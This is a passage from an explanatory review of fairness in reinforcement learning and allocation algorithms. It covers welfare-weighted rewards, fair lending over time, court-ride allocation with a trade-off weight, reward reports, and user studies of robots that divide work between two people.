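In their simulation, ten recipients compete for two items at each step. Two of them always value an item highly, so an agent that maximises total value keeps choosing them. The reward puts a weight of λ = 0.9 on improvements in a welfare score and 0.1 on total value. Agents that kept exact totals shared the items well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps they did no better than agents with no memory, while agents with discounted memories still kept inequality low. A discount factor γₚ of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but max-min needed 0.99.

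Kumar and Yeoh measured inequality with exact, undiscounted totals, and discounting still helped the agents learn to share by that measure. Discounting is therefore useful in training, even if one thinks fairness should count the whole history. The evidence that undiscounted memory fails is weaker, because a million training steps contain only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, and some of the weaker agents were still improving when training stopped. Kumar and Yeoh also didn't test a memory of each person's lead over the worst off. FairQCM used this kind of memory in the lending test, and its values stay small as long as the shares stay close.

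### Sharing one thermostat

People who share a thermostat all get the same temperature, but what each person wants changes during the day. *FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) presents an algorithm for such systems. In its simulated house, someone sleeping wants 62°F, someone working at home 67°F and someone relaxing 77°F. A person counts as satisfied when the setting is within 2.5°F of what they want. With two people asleep and one relaxing, setting the thermostat to the average preference, 67°F, satisfies nobody.

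FAIRO keeps a record of how often the setting has satisfied each person. It selects the person whose record is furthest above or below the others' and learns whether to give that person's wishes more or less weight. The reward is ζ times a fairness term plus (1 − ζ) times a performance term, and the fairness term is highest when all the records match. Zhao and colleagues set the trade-off weight ζ to 0.5 for the thermostat.

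The program also rescales the records after every step, which in effect discounts the past. With the published settings, an experience in the house loses about half its weight in roughly ten simulated hours. The step size behind this determines how long a cold night affects the system's decisions, though Zhao and colleagues present it as a technical choice.

All the people in their tests were simulated: three residents sharing one thermostat, three households with too little water, and three students in a shared virtual-reality class. Zhao and colleagues modelled the students on data from 15 real participants. The table shows the approximate percentage of the time that each of the three people was satisfied under FAIRO and under plain turn-taking.

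| Simulated system | FAIRO | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 64, 65, 64 | 75, 79, 70 |
| Water supply | 54, 54, 54 | 50, 46, 60 |
| Virtual-reality class | 64, 65, 64 | 59, 67, 58 |

Zhao and colleagues report that FAIRO improves fairness by 35% on average, using a measure that they derive from the same records as the reward. However, their table shows that in the house, everyone was satisfied less often with FAIRO than under turn-taking. FAIRO therefore levelled down, making people more equal by leaving everyone worse off. With water and lessons, it helped the worst-off person but left the best-off person somewhat worse off. The fairness term doesn't distinguish these cases, and only the performance term discourages levelling down.

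### Equal chances and equal results

Suppose a program has ten units to give away and flips a coin to decide which of two people gets them all. The generalized Gini function, with weights of 1 for the worse-off person and ½ for the better-off one, gives this policy two different scores:

- **Score of the expected outcomes:** each person can expect 5 units, so the score is 5 + ½ × 5 = 7.5.
- **Expected score of the actual outcomes:** whichever way the coin lands, one person has 0 and the other 10, so the score is 0 + ½ × 10 = 5.

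The first score averages over chance before applying the welfare function, so it measures whether people have equal chances. It is as high for the coin flip as for giving each person 5 units. The second applies the function to each outcome and then averages, so it measures how equal the results are. It is lower for the coin flip because somebody always ends up with nothing. A designer who puts a welfare function into a reward has to choose between the two. With a plain sum, both orders give the same score, which may be why the choice is easy to overlook.

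Whether the reward is based on expected or actual outcomes can change what the agent learns. Suppose the only alternative to the coin is a guaranteed split of 6 and 3, which wastes one unit. The split scores 3 + ½ × 6 = 6 either way. An agent trained on expected outcomes will flip the coin, and an agent trained on actual outcomes will choose the split.

Researchers differ on this choice. Alamdari and colleagues score each possible history and then average, so they would give the coin flip a 5. Siddique and colleagues (2020) apply the Gini function to expected returns, so their best policy may have to randomise. A method described later, which learns from people's comparisons of behaviour, uses both scores.

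When there is one job and two equally good candidates, equal chances may be the most that anyone can offer. Over many small decisions, the scores for expected and actual outcomes move closer together. If the factory robot flips a coin for each of 100 parts, the expected outcomes score 75 and the actual outcomes score about 73 on average. If it takes turns instead, both score 75. An agent rewarded for expected outcomes therefore has no reason to remember whose turn it is.

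### When a fair rule does harm later

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that a lending rule can treat two groups equally today and leave the disadvantaged one worse off afterwards. In their model, a repaid loan earns the bank money and raises the borrower's credit score, while a default costs the bank money and lowers the score. They measure the effect on a group by the average change in its members' scores:

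Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with credit score x, τ(x) is the share of those people given a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in such a borrower's score.

Some invented numbers show how the harm arises. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, and the borrower's score rises by 50 or falls by 100. The disadvantaged group has 100 members:

| Chance of repaying | Members | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in borrower's score |
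|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | +0.5 | +35 |
| 70% | 20 | −0.5 | +5 |
| 50% | 70 | −1.5 | −25 |

The other group has 400 members, of whom 240 have a 90% chance of repaying, 80 have a 70% chance and 80 have a 50% chance. A bank that seeks only profit lends to everyone with a 90% chance, who make up 10% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the other. The disadvantaged group's average score rises by 3.5 points.

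Now suppose the bank must lend to the same share of each group. The most profitable share is 60%, because with a lower one the bank would turn away too many good customers in the larger group. So it also lends to 30 members of the disadvantaged group who have only a 50% chance of repaying, and the group's average score falls by 3 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, profit-seeking alone never lowers a group's average score. In the example, this holds because the bank needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, while a borrower's expected score falls only if that chance is below 67%. Equal opportunity, which here requires equal lending rates among people who would repay, can also help or harm a group, though in some settings it avoids the decline caused by equal lending rates across whole groups. The problem remains when the rule is turned into a penalty, so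 a fairness term in a reward can also lower a group's average score.

They suggest lending in a way that improves scores, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, lending to the 30 most reliable members of the disadvantaged group raises its average score by 4.5 points and reduces the bank's profit from 125 to 115. This approach requires accurate predictions of how each loan will affect the borrower's score. The basic model assumes that being refused has no effect on a person's score, and covers only one round of lending. If the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, the fairness rules lower its average score in fewer cases.

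Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, extend the problem to many rounds and let a refusal reduce an applicant's future ability to repay, for instance because the person turns to more expensive loans. They give the bank a reward for profit, adjusted for risk, and constrain the difference between groups in how often people are offered loans. In a simulation that uses American credit data, the results were:

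| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that ignores later effects | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint that includes later effects | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from having a constraint at all. Modelling later effects brought the result the rest of the way to the 0.10 limit that Wen and colleagues had set. They chose several of the numbers behind those effects by hand, including the one for the harm from a refusal. Their measure counts loan offers, so it doesn't show whether borrowers' finances improved, which was Liu and colleagues' concern.

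Later methods estimate the delayed effect from data and use the estimate as a reward signal, according to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024). *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a rule with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets.

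### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) argue that this missing information is a source of unfairness, because lenders often have the least data about the groups they used to exclude. Two applicants may have the same predicted chance of repaying, say 75%, with a margin of error of 3 points for one and 10 for the other. A cautious lender would prefer the first. Lee and colleagues suggest favoring applicants whose predictions are less certain, for example by approving anyone whose predicted chance plus margin of error exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 80%, only the second applicant would get the loan, and the bank would learn whether that person repays.

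They distinguish six kinds of uncertainty. Three arise before training: how much of the existing inequality to correct, how well the data represent the population, and how well the recorded features measure what matters. The other three concern the model, each individual prediction and the missing outcomes of people who were refused.

Lee and colleagues tested remedies for the last three on simulated loan applications over ten quarters. Three ways of choosing applicants for exploratory loans gave similar results. A fourth method, which counted missed gains and losses as well as actual ones, narrowed the gaps between groups with little or no loss of profit when the data contained moderate historical and measurement bias.

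The reason for that success is uncertain. Their definition of utility subtracts from the bank's total when it refuses someone who would have repaid, but the printed training formula adds the profit the bank could have expected from that person's loan. Maximising this formula raises the predicted repayment chances of refused applicants in general. If the program uses this formula, some of the improvement may come from these higher predictions and not from an accurate account of missed opportunities.

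Exploratory lending also leaves some decisions to chance, like a coin flip. It may help a group over time, but two applicants with identical details can get different answers. Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach non-discrimination law. They also cite research suggesting that customers may object, because people's acceptance of a random procedure depends partly on how familiar it is. A public lottery and a random number inside a credit model might not seem equally fair, even if they offered the same odds.

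More data can reduce several of these uncertainties, but it can't determine how much existing inequality a lender ought to correct. Lee and colleagues treat that as partly a subjective judgment and say the decision-maker should discuss it with the people who have a stake in the result.

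## Asking people how much efficiency to trade for equality

One way to discuss the trade-off between efficiency and equality is to show people how much efficiency they would lose by choosing more equality, then ask how much equality they want. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) tried this with a hypothetical programme of free rides to court. They also worked out how a computer can find the best policy once somebody has chosen the trade-off.

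### Rides to court

When a defendant in the United States misses a court date, the judge often issues a warrant. The police can then arrest the person at their next encounter, and weeks or months in jail may follow. Some people miss court because they have no way to get there, so a public defender's office, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, might pay for rides. Suppose it has money for only some of its clients. The obvious rule is to rank them by benefit per dollar:

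ρ = (chance of appearing with a ride − chance of appearing without one) / cost of the ride

The office then works down the list until the money runs out. This aims to get the most court appearances from the budget, but it favours people who live near the courthouse. Say a ride costs $5 a mile each way and guarantees that the client appears. For a client 2 miles away with a 25% chance of missing court, the ride costs $20 and the score is 0.25 / 20 = 0.0125. A client 8 miles away, whose ride costs $80, would have to be certain to miss court without a ride to score as high.

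Chohlas-Wood and colleagues applied this rule to 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, where Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients. They estimated each client's chance of appearing from details such as age, race, charge, past attendance and distance. With a budget of $50,000 a year, average spending under the rule would be $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. An earlier version of the paper, by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), used 22,283 cases and a budget of $80,000, and found averages of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

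Both calculations assume that everyone who gets a ride turns up. This is optimistic, since the earlier version cites evidence that offering rides without targeting them may not raise attendance.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object to requiring the office to spend equally on each group, because if one group's rides cost more, this rule usually buys fewer rides in total and more people end up with warrants. They would rather ask the people in charge how many court appearances they are willing to lose for a smaller spending gap, and then look for the policy that fits the answer.

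### From a trade-off to a policy

They score a policy π by its benefits to individuals minus a penalty for unequal spending:

U(π) = E[r] − Σ λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending on everyone|

In the simplest version, r is 1 if a client appears in court and 0 if not, so E[r] is the appearance rate. An office could also count the ride itself as a benefit, or give extra weight to clients who often meet the police, because a warrant is more likely to put them in jail. The trade-off weight λ, which multiplies the spending gaps, can differ between groups, and the groups can overlap, as race and gender do.

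Suppose the office spends $7 per person on one group and $3 per person on another group of the same size. Each is $2 away from the average of $5, so the penalty is 4λ. At λ = 0.004 the penalty is 0.016, so the office would give up as many as 16 appearances per 1,000 clients to close the gap. At λ = 0.0006 it would give up at most two.

To find the best policy, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the probabilities that each kind of client gets each option, such as a ride or nothing. There are three kinds of limit:

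- The probabilities for each kind of client add up to 1.
- Average spending stays within the budget.
- Each group's spending gap lies between −w and w, where w is an extra unknown for that group.

The program maximises expected benefit minus λ times each w. It needs these extra unknowns because an absolute value is not a weighted sum. Since a larger w only lowers the score, the program shrinks each one until it equals the size of the gap. With 1,000 kinds of client, ten groups and five options, an ordinary computer solves it in one or two seconds. The earlier version proves that the problem becomes intractable in general if the score can take any form.

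If the only choice is between a ride and nothing, the solution is simple: each group gets its own cut-off, and clients whose benefit per dollar is above their group's cut-off get rides. With more options, ranking by benefit per dollar can fail even when there is only one group. The earlier version gives an example with an average budget of $1 per person:

| Kind of client | Share of clients | Appears with no help | With a $1 voucher | With a $10 ride |
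|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds strongly | 10% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Responds weakly | 90% | 10% | 12% | 20% |

A voucher gives more benefit per dollar than a ride for both kinds of client. But giving everyone a voucher produces an appearance rate of 13.8%, while the linear program's plan, which spends the same money on rides for the first kind alone, produces 15%.

In the factory, a penalty on the gap flipped the robot from one extreme split to another, because every part moved from the faster worker to the slower one reduced output by the same amount. Clients differ, so raising λ shifts spending more gradually here. The first dollars moved buy rides for the most promising people in the underserved group and reduce total appearances only slightly, while later dollars reduce them more. Once λ is large enough to equalise spending, raising it further changes nothing. If the rule that produces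 the most appearances spends less on Vietnamese clients than on white clients, no value of λ will make the program spend more on Vietnamese clients.

### Learning who benefits

The linear program requires an estimate of how much each option helps each client, which nobody can know when a programme is new. Researchers usually find out with a randomised trial, but a trial keeps spending money on people even when early results suggest it won't help them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead used bandit algorithms, which update their estimates after every client and solve the linear program again.

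They compared the two approaches in 2,000 simulated runs, each with 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients, a budget of $5,000 and a choice of a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. The two best algorithms were a version of the upper confidence bound method and Thompson sampling, which picks at random among the estimates that fit the data so far and acts as if its pick were true. Both had far less regret than random assignment, and at any point in the run they had found a better policy for future clients. A full randomised trial also ended with a nearly ideal policy, but more clients missed court dates during the trial. Stopping the trial early reduced the number of missed dates but produced a worse policy.

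The table shows how far average spending on Vietnamese clients fell below the overall target of $5.

| Algorithm | No penalty (λ = 0) | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | $3.36 | $2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | $2.19 | $1.21 |
| Mostly best guess, sometimes random | $2.38 | $1.29 |

The penalty narrowed the gap by about a dollar in each case. The choice of algorithm mattered just as much: Thompson sampling without the penalty left about the same gap as the upper confidence bound method with it. An office that set λ carefully but let its engineers pick the algorithm could end up with a gap as large as if it had used no penalty.

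The size of the penalty is unclear, because the 2024 paper gives λ as 0.0006 in describing the simulation and 0.004 in reporting these gaps. The data are also partly artificial. About 90% of clients in Santa Clara appear without help, but for the simulation in the earlier version, the researchers lowered this to 51% overall and set it at 71% for Vietnamese clients, partly to resemble other cities and partly to increase the conflict between appearances and equal spending. The comparison is good evidence about ways of learning, but it doesn't predict what a programme in Santa Clara would achieve.

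Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much data a randomised trial needs to find a nearly optimal policy. Adding the penalty doesn't change this bound, because the office can calculate spending gaps exactly from the policy itself. A penalty on unequal appearance rates would lack this advantage, because the office would have to learn those rates from data too.

### What the public chose

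The researchers, not stakeholders, set λ in these simulations. They picked a value that put the ideal policy somewhere between maximizing appearances and equalizing spending. Separately, they asked members of the public what trade-off they would make.

A survey company selected the 297 respondents to match the American population by sex, age and ethnicity. They read about an imaginary district with equal numbers of Black and white clients, where Black clients live farther from court. They then chose among five ready-made policies, each shown with how the money would be split and how many people would avoid jail. One policy produced the most court appearances, and another split the money equally. Some respondents saw the policies in reverse order, to offset any pull towards the first option.

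The vast majority were willing to lose some appearances to spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both chose roughly equal spending on average, but answers varied widely within each party, gender and racial group. The earlier version reports a similar survey of 136 Americans, which asked about shares of rides instead of money. On average, both parties gave about half the rides to Black clients.

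The two surveys agree less than they seem to. If Black clients live farther away, giving them an equal number of rides means spending more on them, so equal rides and equal spending are different policies. Respondents may have favoured whichever kind of equality the question offered. In the larger survey, equal spending was also the middle of the five options, a position that doesn't change when the order is reversed. A survey with equal spending at one end of the list would help show how much its position affects the result.

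A single value of λ also can't represent all the respondents. If half of them wanted the most appearances and the other half wanted to spend well above parity on Black clients, the average could be equal spending, which nobody chose. Even for individual respondents, no λ can explain a choice to spend more on Black clients than on white ones, because the formula penalizes a gap equally in either direction. Respondents who made that choice might have wanted equal numbers of rides or compensation for other disadvantages, and each goal would need a different formula.

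Even a choice of equal spending gives only a lower bound on a person's λ. In the example with spending of $7 and $3, suppose that closing the gap leads to 5 fewer appearances per 1,000 clients. Someone who still prefers equal spending has a λ above 0.00125, but it could be ten times that.

The respondents were also judging for other people, since they were neither Santa Clara's clients, who face the warrants, nor the lawyers who would run the programme. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call the survey illustrative and leave it to others to work out a real office's preferences. The survey is good evidence that many Americans reject pure efficiency in a case like this, but much weaker evidence for any particular λ.

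### Finished policies or weights in advance

People can judge finished policies more easily than they can choose λ. Hardly anyone has a view on whether a dollar of spending gap is worth 0.0006 or 0.004 of an appearance rate, but most people can say whether they would accept 40 more missed court dates for equal spending. In the earlier version, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing policymakers a series of such comparisons and then selecting the λ that best matches their answers. That λ only summarises what people want in one setting, and there is no reason to expect it to suit another programme. FAReL, which trains many policies for people to choose from, also lets people see the consequences before they decide.

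The method has two weaknesses. First, whoever lists the policies decides what people can choose. None of the survey's five options raised the budget, and none asked judges to stop issuing warrants for missed court dates, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say might reduce jail time more simply and effectively than rides. Second, the method requires knowing each policy's consequences in advance. An office that needs a bandit algorithm to learn whom rides help can't yet tell people how many fewer court appearances equal spending would produce. It could ask for a provisional choice based on estimates and ask again once it has data, but by then some clients would have received or gone without a ride because of the provisional choice.

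People may also be unwilling to say openly how much they value racial equality. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention an indirect approach, in which people choose from pairs of similar, realistic scenarios and a program infers the trade-off from their choices.

### A reward for each stakeholder

In *Learning to Be Fair*, one score represents the whole decision. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, propose a framework that gives every stakeholder a separate reward and looks for a compromise afterwards. For a loan, the stakeholders might be the bank, the applicant and a regulator. Each rates combinations of a decision and its outcome from 0 to 1, and a reward model learns to predict the ratings for new cases. A second model predicts how likely each outcome is. Together they give the reward that a stakeholder can expect from each decision:

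expected reward = Σ (probability of the outcome) × (stakeholder's rating of that decision and outcome)

Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a loan. The bank rates a repaid loan 1, a default 0 and a refusal 0.7. The applicant rates these 1, 0.5 and 0. Granting the loan has an expected reward of 0.6 for the bank and 0.8 for the applicant, while refusing it gives 0.7 and 0. The bank would refuse if it considered only its own reward, but a rule that maximizes the lower of the two rewards would grant the loan.

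Vineis and colleagues try several compromise rules, including max-min and Nash bargaining, and score each on measures such as accuracy, profit and demographic parity. Users supply a weight for each measure, and the framework selects the rule with the highest weighted score. It can also show users the full ranking before they settle on a rule.

These weights are hard to interpret because the framework rescales each measure so that the worst rule gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose rule P is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and rule Q is 80% accurate with no gap. With equal weights they tie, since each is best on one measure and worst on the other. Now add a third rule that is 60% accurate and has the same 30-point gap. Nobody would choose it, but the accuracy scale now starts at 60%, so Q's accuracy score rises from 0 to 0.91 and Q beats P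 by 0.95 to 0.5. A user who sets weights in advance can't know what trade-off they imply until the list of rules is complete.

Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on loan records from Lending Club, an American lender, and on data from an experiment in which families of infants received home visits. In the lending test, strategies that relied on prediction alone tended to be more accurate, but they did worse on demographic parity and recommended a narrower range of decisions. The compromise rules did better on the measures overall. Making the stakeholders more self-interested increased the conflict between performance and fairness. More data and a stronger prediction model raised accuracy and profit for single-objective strategies, without similar gains in fairness.

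No bank, applicant, regulator or parent took part. The researchers wrote the stakeholders' rewards themselves from rules of thumb and added random noise. The regulator's reward already favoured access to credit for vulnerable applicants, so some of the improvement in parity may reflect that built-in preference. The comparisons were only with prediction and with single stakeholders, so they don't show whether several learned rewards would beat one fairness term chosen by an engineer.

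The framework also assumes honest ratings, which real people might not give. An applicant who rated every refusal 0 and every loan 1 would pull most compromise rules towards approval. Vineis and colleagues leave strategic answers like this, and collecting preferences from actual stakeholders, to future work. Other ways of merging conflicting judgments, discussed later, have been tested more.

### When the law forbids the group term

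Policymakers who know how much equality people want may still not be legally free to pursue it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that the law often bars policymakers from explicitly using race, ethnicity or other protected traits to allocate scarce resources. They add that aiming for parity between racial groups is illegal in some American settings, but don't specify which.

Their own method is open to criticism on both points. The penalty refers to racial groups, so the program gives each group a different cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.010 appearances per dollar for white clients and 0.006 for Vietnamese clients, a white client and a Vietnamese client who would each gain 0.008 get different decisions because of their race.

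Leaving race out of the calculation doesn't eliminate the gap, which comes largely from distance. Ignoring a protected trait can also do harm. The earlier version cites research showing that risk scores without gender overestimate how likely women are to reoffend, which may keep more women in detention.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest using geography or socioeconomic status instead. Santa Clara is segregated, so a penalty on spending gaps between neighbourhoods would probably also narrow the gap between white and Vietnamese clients. It would also help white clients in distant neighbourhoods and do nothing extra for Vietnamese clients who live near the court. That may be fairer if distance is the real disadvantage, but survey respondents considered a different trade-off, so an office that switched to neighbourhoods would need to run a new survey.

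### Putting the choice on record

Most people affected by a reward function never learn that somebody chose a λ. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose that developers publish a document explaining what their system optimises and why. The report's six sections cover basic details, the goal, the people and institutions involved, the technical design, the tests, and plans for maintenance. The last section includes a log of changes, because the effects of a system that keeps learning may appear only after it is in use.

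Several of the questions are directly about fairness terms. Designers have to state which measures are in the reward and where they came from. If the reward combines several terms, they explain how they chose to scale them. They also list measures that they monitor but leave out of the reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups, and explain why they left them out. For the ride programme, the office could record there that it penalises gaps between neighbourhoods for legal reasons and tracks gaps between racial groups separately.

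Such a report would also need to specify one value of λ, who chose it, and whether "equal" refers to dollars or rides. Other questions are whether people can contest a decision and what would trigger a review. One possible trigger is a demand from a stakeholder group with the power to require an audit.

Gilbert (2022), in a summary of *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, the white paper that introduced reward reports, expects them to help regulators hold designers liable for harm. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for systems including a traffic controller, a film recommender and a chatbot, but they didn't test whether writing a report changes a design or makes it fairer. A designer can fill in every section truthfully without consulting anyone. The public would then know which λ the designer picked and could object to it, but only the audit trigger would let anyone outside the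 organisation force a review.

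## Checking a robot's fairness formula against its teammates' ratings

A designer can know exactly how much weight a reward gives to fairness and still not know whether the robot's teammates will find it fair. The designer can find out by building the formula into a robot and asking the people who work with it. Two research groups have done this for systems that divide work between two people. One guaranteed each person a minimum share and varied the size of that minimum. The other tried to equalise how much each person could use their skills and do tasks they liked, then replaced its formula after the first users rated the robot poorly.

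### A guaranteed share

Claure and colleagues give each worker at least a share v of the turns and let the upper confidence bound algorithm assign the rest. The strict version divides time into blocks of 1/v turns and reserves one turn per block for each worker. With two workers and a minimum of 25%, a block has four turns. The first worker gets turn one, the second gets turn three, and the algorithm gives turns two and four to whoever currently has the higher average plus uncertainty bonus. After t turns, nobody's share can be more than 1/t below the minimum. A looser version picks a worker at random some of the time, which guarantees the minimum only on average, so a worker could still get less than the minimum by chance.

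This is a constraint on the policy, and the reward still counts only performance. In the factory, where the workers fit 90% and 60% of their parts in time, a robot that already knew these rates would get the following results:

| Minimum share | Turns the algorithm controls | Largest share for the faster worker | Parts fitted per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 100% | 90 |
| 25% | Half | 75% | 82.5 |
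| 33% | A third | 67% | 80 |
| 50% | None | 50% | 75 |

Claure and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is close to the ordinary algorithm's, but its output can still be lower because they measure regret against the best policy that gives the same guarantee. Regret therefore includes the output lost while learning who is faster, but not the output lost to the guarantee. For two workers, the main part of the bound on the learning loss is the usual one multiplied by (1 − 2v)/(1 − v), where v is the minimum share guaranteed to each worker. This factor is two thirds at a minimum of 25% and a half at 33%. The learning loss shrinks because the reserved turns also provide information about the slower worker. Over a million parts with a 25% minimum, the bound limits the learning loss to roughly 500 fitted parts, while the guarantee itself reduces output by 75,000.

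### What the Tetris players thought

Claure and colleagues tested minimum shares of 25%, 33% and 50% on 282 people from Amazon's online job marketplace, Mechanical Turk. Pairs of players shared a game of Tetris, in which falling blocks have to fit together. On each of 30 turns, the program gave one player control of seven consecutive blocks. The program's reward was that player's average score per turn. The researchers defined the weaker player as the one who had done worse by the end.

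In pilot games, a version with no minimum divided the blocks much as the 25% version did, because thirty turns gave the algorithm little time to start consistently favouring one player. The researchers therefore left that version out. As a result, the study compares degrees of fairness and doesn't show how people react to a robot with no fairness rule.

Weaker players trusted the system more at 33% than at 25%. Their trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. The evidence for any effect on trust is weaker than reported, because the printed test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.045, not 0.025.

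Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three minimum shares. The only clear gap was in games with a 25% minimum, where weaker players rated their own allocation 3.97 out of 7 and stronger players rated theirs 4.82. One participant wrote that favouring the better player "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

These results don't establish a threshold between 25% and 33%. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* overstated them when it later summarised them as showing that weaker players found 25% unfair, while both kinds of player found 33% fair. A rating of 3.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, and Claure and colleagues decided to compare weaker and stronger players only after noticing a difference in the data. Most players in the 33% games also received nearly equal numbers of blocks.

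Team scores did not differ significantly either, and the median score rose with the minimum share. Weaker players scored less per turn in the 25% games. Claure and colleagues suggest that long waits may have made them try less hard. The algorithm could also have caused some of this drop, because it gives a player who starts badly fewer turns to recover.

A second Tetris experiment, in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2022), used a much larger inequality. In some of its 116 pairs, the program gave 90% of the blocks to one player, chosen at random, and 10% to the other. In the rest, the players had equal shares. On a five-point scale, players with few blocks rated the fairness of the distribution 2.81, players with equal shares 3.66 and favoured players 3.84. Whether players believed a person or an AI was allocating the blocks made no significant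 difference to their ratings.

Here the unequal teams did better, averaging 896 points against 548 for the equal teams. Skill can't explain this, because the favoured players were chosen at random. Claure and colleagues suggest that players with equal shares may have followed conflicting strategies. Control could pass to the other player after every block, whereas players in the earlier experiment kept it for seven blocks. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. Among teams that thought an AI was in charge, the estimated difference was 194 points, with a standard error of 175.

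### A perfect score that people rated 3.33

The robot in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* runs a virtual bakery. In each round it gives two people a kit of cookies to decorate. "Letters" cookies are quick because people drag whole letters into place, while "squares" cookies make them build each letter by clicking small boxes. The researchers measured each participant's speed at both tasks and asked which decorations they liked, using themes likely to provoke strong feelings, such as a local football team and its rival.

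The first fairness formula compares how much ability the two people get to use:

F_c = (Σ c₁ⱼT₁ⱼ − Σ c₂ⱼT₂ⱼ) / (average number of kits per person)

Here cᵢⱼ is person i's ability at task j, from 0 to 1, and Tᵢⱼ is the number of kits of that type the person receives. A second term, F_p, is the same but uses preferences instead of abilities. When all the kits are gone, the robot's reward is 1 − |F_c + F_p| / 2. A rival robot is rewarded only for efficiency, E, which is people's average ability at the kits they receive.

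The researchers simulated 500,000 teams and kept the 7,072 in which the fair robot's fairness reward exceeded the efficient robot's by more than 0.60. They gave each participant a simulated teammate chosen so that the pair would resemble one of these teams. Participants believed the teammate was a person they had just met. This was a favourable test for the formula, which predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7.

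The six participants rated the fair robot 3.33 on average and the efficient robot 2.67. Teams decorated fewer cookies with the fair robot (19.23) than with the efficient one (24.55). Participants largely agreed that it is fair for people to do what they are best at, but the formula equalises the ability that each person uses, which can mean taking suitable work away from the more able person.

For example, suppose a participant has the group's average abilities, 0.92 at letters and 0.26 at squares, and an invented teammate has 0.70 and 0.20. The robot has eight kits of each type and gives each person eight kits. The efficient robot gives the participant all the letters. A robot that equalises ability gives the participant three letters and five squares, so that each person's abilities, added up over their kits, come to 4.06 for the participant and 4.10 for the teammate. The participant then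 gets fewer letters than the teammate despite being better at them.

Another flaw is that unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other, because the formula adds the two terms before ignoring the sign. If one person gets far more suitable work and the other gets far more enjoyable work, the reward can still be a perfect 1, although both might feel cheated.

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, had already found a similar gap between fairness formulas and people's opinions. About a third of participants considered the results of mathematically proven fair-division algorithms less than fair. They often objected that the algorithms didn't account for different ideas of fairness or for social behaviour. Turning preferences into numbers through an interface also led to errors.

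### Replacing equality with equity

The bakery researchers turned to equity, which the psychologist J. Stacy Adams described in the 1960s as an equal ratio of outcomes to inputs. In the new formula, a person's outcome is the amount of work they like and their input is their total ability:

F_E = (Σ p₁ⱼT₁ⱼ / Σ c₁ⱼ) − (Σ p₂ⱼT₂ⱼ / Σ c₂ⱼ)

The preferences pᵢⱼ also run from 0 to 1. If two people's total abilities are 1.2 and 0.8, the formula favours giving the more able person one and a half times as much enjoyable work. The complete reward is:

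R = 0.7 × E + 0.3 × (1 − |F_E|′)

The trade-off weight λ = 0.7 multiplies efficiency, and |F_E|′ is the size of the inequity, rescaled with the smallest and largest values from the first study. The researchers chose the weight themselves. Earlier work had suggested that people want a robot to respect their preferences only if the team doesn't lose too much efficiency, but nobody asked the participants how much loss they would accept.

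The change doesn't fully address the original complaint. According to the researchers, the most able participants wanted more of the work they were best at, while the equity term gives able people more of the work they like. On average, the seven participants in the second study were better at letters (ability of 0.85, versus 0.24 for squares) but preferred squares (preference of 0.90, versus 0.07 for letters).

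The researchers had selected teams in which the participant was the more able member but preferred the task they were worse at, while the teammate preferred the task they were better at. In simulations, the new reward helped such teams most. When both members preferred what they were good at, the two robots divided the work in much the same way.

The efficient robot gave participants letters in all eight rounds. The new robot gave them letters in 4.43 rounds on average and their preferred task in the other 3.57. The table compares both studies, with ratings out of 7:

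| Result | Study 1: efficient | Study 1: first formula | Study 2: efficient | Study 2: equity formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies completed | 24.55 | 19.23 | 16.30 | 14.45 |
| Fairness on abilities | 4.00 | 3.67 | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Fairness on preferences | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Overall fairness | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

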